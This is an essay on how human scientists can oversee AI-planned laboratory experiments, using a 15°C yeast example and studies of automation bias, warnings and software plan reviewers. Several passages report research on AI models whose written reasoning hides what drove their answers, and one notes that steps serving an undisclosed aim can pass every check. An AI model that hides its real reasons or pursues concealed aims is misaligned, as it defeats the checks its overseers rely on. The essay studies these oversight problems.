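| Is 15 a typing error? | No help | The planner meant a low temperature, though perhaps not this one | Gives both the usual and the new temperature |
| Can this yeast grow at 15°C? | No help | No help | Notebook entry 41 |
| Is 48 hours long enough? | No help | No help | Six doublings turn 0.01 into 0.64 |
| What would count as failure? | No help | No help | A reading below 0.2 beside a warm flask that has grown |
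| Is 15°C the best temperature to try? | No help | No help | No help |

The planner could have used the same wording as the fluent version to justify 12°C or 20°C, even though that version may well be true and a yeast specialist might find it reasonable. In the checkable version, a different temperature would need a different notebook entry and a different prediction, so there are more ways to catch a wrong number. The final instruction is meant to stop an executor who sees slow growth from raising the temperature without telling anyone.

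Even the checkable version of the justification doesn't mention hazards. That omission hardly matters for experiments on baker's yeast, but for work like the explosives research at Texas Tech, the justification would need a line giving the known hazards and the largest permitted amount, preferably from a source that the planner didn't write.

The word "deliberate" is weak evidence too, because a planner that wrote 15 by mistake and then had to justify it could call the mistake deliberate. The notebook entry is a better safeguard, but only if it exists and someone reads it. Lawyers have had the same problem with citations in court filings. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes a database of more than 1,400 cases in which courts dealt with AI errors. One lawyer in Alabama learned that he had cited an invented precedent, promised it wouldn't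 happen again, and cited more nonexistent cases in the next sentence. If software opened entry 41 beside the instruction, the executor at least wouldn't have to search for it.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

An LLM's account of its reasoning can leave out what led to its answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

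In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found a different kind of failure without planting any hints. They asked models whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X. Some models gave the same answer to both questions and argued plausibly for it each time. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length first, so this fault may be fading as models improve. All of these models are now old. Both papers studied the reasoning a model writes before it answers. A justification that a planner writes afterwards for a reader could be even further from the real cause of its choice.

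This objection has little force when the error is a slip. The executor can divide 48 hours by eight and look up entry 41 regardless of why the planner chose 15°C. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) argue similarly in *The Socratic PAUSE* that AI can help to justify a scientific claim but cannot provide the final justification for its own claims. They don't accept agreement between AI models as independent verification, and they want researchers to check claims against sources, tests or observations outside the conversation. In the yeast experiment, the notebook entry and the warm flask meet that standard, but the sentence about aroma compounds doesn't.

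These measures do little to protect against a step that serves an undisclosed aim, because the step's stated reason can pass every check. Hidden aims require other safeguards, such as having people review what a whole series of experiments could produce.

### Plans that the executor can't judge

A capable AI planner may also propose sound steps for reasons that none of the scientists carrying them out can follow. If scientists had to understand each step before carrying it out, the laboratory would lose some of the planner's best ideas.

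Mathematicians already face an extreme version of this. Celik and Al-Hashimi describe AI-generated work on the generalized Riemann hypothesis in some 17 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean. Independent researchers reported that the code compiled within hours, but expect that understanding it may take years. Compiling confirms that the conclusion follows from the formal statement and its definitions, but mathematicians still have to judge whether the statement and definitions capture the intended problem. So people can have good grounds for accepting that a conclusion follows before they understand why it does.

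Laboratories have no equivalent of a proof assistant for checking experiments, but a prediction and a stopping condition let the executor do a small part of that checking. An executor who knows nothing about aroma compounds can still see that the measurement from the flasks is 0.05 when it should be 0.6. This works only where failure shows early and does no harm. In dangerous work, the executor needs help from someone who understands the step, and has to be willing to ask for it.

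People seem less willing to admit ignorance once an AI has offered an answer. In five experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Participants could always decline to answer. The AI nearly always got these questions wrong, so deferring to it was not a sensible way to save effort. In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 3%. In another, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9.

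The last experiment came closest to the situation of a scientist carrying out an AI's plan, because people saw the AI's answer whether or not they had asked for it. The share of questions they declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%. When people earned ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, the share fell from 39% to 7%.

The film trivia participants rarely pressed the "I don't know" button, so adding the same option to a laboratory form may achieve little by itself, although chemistry is very different from film trivia and a scientist who guesses wrong has more to lose than ten cents. The checkpoint that Celik and Al-Hashimi propose ends in a recorded decision to accept, revise, reject or defer. Anyone who defers has to record what evidence is still missing, which makes not knowing a normal result with a next step. The checkpoint has not been tested, so nobody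 knows yet whether researchers would defer more often than the film participants chose "I don't know".

### When people stop reading

If the planner is good, nearly every justification will be fine, and people will stop reading them, often with good reason, much as clinicians learn to ignore alerts.

The earlier figures were one wrong step in 10,000 and 2,400 minutes lost to each. If a plan has 20 steps and each justification takes a minute to read, one plan in 500 contains a wrong step. Finding it takes 10,000 minutes of reading, about four times what it would have wasted. If the planner justified only the two most unusual steps in each plan, the reading would take 1,000 minutes for each wrong step and would be worthwhile, provided that the wrong step was one of the two.

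That proviso is a problem because a planner that departs from normal practice by mistake won't mark the step as unusual, so the steps have to be identified another way. A program that compares each plan with the group's standard protocol could flag 15°C as a change from 30°C without evaluating whether the change was a good idea.

Planting errors is another way to keep people reading. Airports do this by projecting fake weapons onto X-ray images of real luggage. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2007), in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, found that people miss far more targets when only 1% or 2% of images contain one than when half do. Several remedies failed, but short practice sessions helped if targets were common in them and people got immediate feedback. Afterwards, people kept a better threshold for reporting a target, even when targets were rare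 again and feedback stopped.

In these experiments, rarity changed people's response bias but not their sensitivity. Planted errors would therefore probably make executors question more sound steps as well as more wrong ones, which is worthwhile when the work is dangerous. But a laboratory would have to intercept each planted error before anyone acted on it, and staff who knew this might start to assume that real errors would be intercepted too.

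### Making people think before they accept

A laboratory can ask more of the scientist who carries out a plan instead of the AI that wrote it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this approach with 199 people recruited online, who looked at pictures of meals and chose an ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw them only after making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

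These three small obstacles worked about equally well. Taken together, they reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48% when choosing the ingredient to remove. People chose the right ingredient in 27% of these cases, up from 8%, but this was still below the 49% for people with no AI.

Buçinca and colleagues found no difference in performance across all the questions. Since people did better when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse when it was right. The averages imply that their accuracy in those cases fell from about 72% to about 67%. On the full task, which included choosing a replacement, performance on the AI's mistakes improved significantly only among people who enjoy effortful thinking.

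Writing a reason seems to work better than just pausing. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, ran an experiment in a university data science course. Students drafted a research proposal, and GPT-4.1 suggested eight changes to it. Four suggestions were deliberately bad, including one that offered a misapplied or invented theory with fictitious references. All 129 students in the main comparison accepted or rejected each suggestion separately, and about half also had to write why.

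Students who had to write reasons accepted 41% of the bad suggestions, while those who didn't have to accepted 65%. They also accepted slightly more of the good ones. Their reasons were often poor. Students defended bad suggestions with remarks such as "it's reasonable", and one supported the invented theory with "extra evidence always nice". Some rejected every bad suggestion using the same phrase. The benefit may therefore have come less from the reasons than from the extra time. Excluding students who accepted everything, the median student took about five minutes to make the eight decisions when reasons were required and two minutes when they weren't.

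The students had to give a reason whether they accepted or rejected a suggestion. A laboratory could easily make the mistake of requiring a written explanation only from someone who refuses a step. Following the plan is usually less work already, and this rule would add to the work of refusing.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) found that rewards and feedback had a similar effect. They gave 450 people reasoning problems whose obvious answer is wrong, and a chatbot secretly set to give confident wrong answers to some of the problems. About half the participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after each problem whether they had been right. When these participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others.

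The table compares these three experiments. The d′ values are calculated from the two rates, and the figures for correct advice in the first row are the rough estimates above.

| What people had to do or were given | Wrong advice followed | Correct advice followed | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide first, wait or ask for the advice | 64% → 48% | 72% → 67% | 0.2 → 0.5 |
| Write a reason for each decision | 65% → 41% | 81% → 86% | 0.5 → 1.3 |
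| Rewards and immediate feedback | 80% → 58% | 88% → 92% | 0.3 → 1.2 |

The tasks were too different for a ranking, but sensitivity rose in all three. It barely changed when researchers added explanations to advice on used cars and factual claims. For these kinds of advice, getting people to do some work of their own was more effective than giving them explanations.

None of the participants was a scientist following a protocol, and each measure would be harder to use at the bench. Deciding first suits familiar work. The executor could write down the temperature they expect before opening the plan, and 15°C would then stand out, but they would have nothing to write for a condition that nobody has tried. Most experiments lack immediate feedback. Shaw and Nave combined it with money, so their result can't show whether money alone would have been as effective. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments,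 people with money at stake but no such feedback consulted the AI less and gave more correct answers, though still fewer than people without AI. Writing a reason is the easiest of the three to transfer, because it needs only a notebook and a few minutes.

### Accountability and warnings

People are accountable when they expect to have to explain their performance to someone. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that students made fewer omission and commission errors in a simulated flight task when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. This suggests that a laboratory should be careful about what it holds people accountable for, because an executor who answers only for finishing experiments on time has a reason to ask fewer questions.

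The result did not carry over to professionals. When Mosier and colleagues made airline pilots accountable, the pilots' performance did not change significantly. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Many trained scientists presumably feel responsible for their experiments too, so telling them that they are may add little. It is less clear from this work how accountability affects whether people follow correct advice.

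Warnings take less effort than justifications, and their wording matters. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had students classify images of tissue from patients with an invented disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI gave them advice that was wrong in a consistent direction. In the first experiment, with 175 students, those told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed less of its bad advice than those told it was right 80% of the time, although the two statements mean the same thing. This suggests that scientists would scrutinize an AI planner more if they were told its failure rate instead of its success rate.

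A general warning that AI can be wrong or biased also helped, but warned participants still made more errors with the AI than people who worked without it, on a task that people could do well unaided. A general warning doesn't show which advice is wrong. It can prompt people to check when checking is easy, as it was here, but it may only make them doubt good and bad advice alike when checking is hard.

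More specific warnings may affect only the tasks they name. Scientific American describes a Boston University study in which researchers told students that ChatGPT often summarised academic sources inaccurately and struggled with complex mathematics. The students then checked its summaries more often but not its mathematics. Some said they had trusted it with mathematics from the start, and others said they were short of time. An executor working against a timer could leave the doubling calculation unchecked for the same reasons.

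### Confidence signals and arguments for both sides

A planner could also show a confidence level for each step to help people decide which steps to check. The follow-up to Qazi's trial in Pakistan, with 72 physicians, found that cues about the AI's accuracy raised diagnostic scores. This suggests that the physicians gained more from avoiding wrong advice than they lost from missing correct advice. Doctors are a better guide to how trained scientists would behave than online volunteers are, so this is some of the more relevant evidence for any of the alternatives.

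Buçinca and colleagues also tried a confidence signal, which showed a percentage whenever their simulated AI was unsure, but people did no better with it than with a plain explanation. The usefulness of such a signal depends on how closely the AI's confidence matches its accuracy. If an AI planner were confident about a wrong temperature, the signal would direct the attention of the scientist carrying out the plan to other steps.

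Another approach is to have the AI argue against its own answer. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people questions about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. Most had no relevant training. Participants could question an older GPT model whose own answers were right three-quarters of the time. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers.

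In an exploratory analysis, those who had read both sides did better when the model was wrong, but they weren't reliably more accurate overall (73%, compared with 69% for the rest and 75% for the model alone). They moved less towards the model's answer, but the reduction was not reliably larger when the answer was wrong. That looks more like general caution than an improved ability to spot errors. The probabilities they gave for their final answers were also less accurate. If someone can't tell which argument is better, reading equally good cases for 15°C and 30°C doesn't help them choose.

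### Software that reviews the plan first

A program can check a plan before any person sees it, and its checks don't become less careful after many plans turn out to be fine. *ChemTriage* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM-based reviewers on 102 cases built from 34 published chemical syntheses. The cases for each synthesis had the same plan but differed in one laboratory record. In one set, the plan called for a fixed volume of a reagent. The right response was to approve the plan when the record showed that the batch on the shelf was strong enough, to ask a person when the record gave no strength, and to reject the plan when the record showed that the batch was less than half as strong as needed.

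An executor could easily miss the weak batch, because the plan contains no mistake. ChemTriage lists everything the plan requires and matches each item to a record. Later stages cannot overturn a documented failure on one of the plan's stated criteria. Zhang, Hao and colleagues compared ChemTriage with a single model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and with a committee of specialist models.

| Correct response | Single model | Committee | ChemTriage |
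|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a sound plan | 15.6% | 51.7% | 38.2% |
| Ask a person when a record is missing | 84.8% | 14.3% | 84.8% |
| Reject a plan that conflicts with a record | 78.8% | 75.9% | 90.9% |

In one case, the committee's lead model recommended rejecting the plan, but the program that combined the opinions discarded the objections because they lacked the right form of reference. It then approved the plan because no objections remained. When the researchers fed in all three possible recommendations, the program turned each into an approval. A laboratory that asks people for objections could create the same problem if its paperwork excludes objections because of how they are referenced.

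ChemTriage let few bad plans through and didn't reject any plan that it should have approved or queried, but it held back more than 60% of the sound plans so that a person could clarify something. Only a third of the plans in the test were sound. If 95 of every 100 plans in a real laboratory were sound, ChemTriage would, at the same rates, hold about 59 sound plans along with four or five of the five bad ones, so more than nine in ten of its queries would be needless. People who receive mostly needless queries learn to approve the held plans without checking them. The extra review was also less independent than it might seem, since ChemTriage uses Sol as its second reviewer. ChemTriage and Sol made the same mistake in 18 of the 19 cases that both got wrong.

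Other software repairs protocols as well as checking them. *LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for wrong values, missing steps and contradictions, proposes the smallest change that would fix each one, and records the change with the evidence for it. If the evidence can't settle a scientific ambiguity, the system leaves it to a person. In tests on 2,000 deliberately damaged protocols and on real errors from protocols by student teams in a biology competition, it corrected errors better than leading LLMs did.

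One type of damage replaced a valid setting with an unsuitable one, such as an incubation temperature of 4°C where the original had 37°C. A program that has learned to undo such changes might misclassify a deliberate 15°C as damage and restore the usual 30°C. The change would be on record, unlike a silent correction at the bench, but the executor would receive an ordinary-looking protocol with nothing in it to question. A justification that marks the departure and cites its source would give both the program and the executor a reason to leave the temperature alone.
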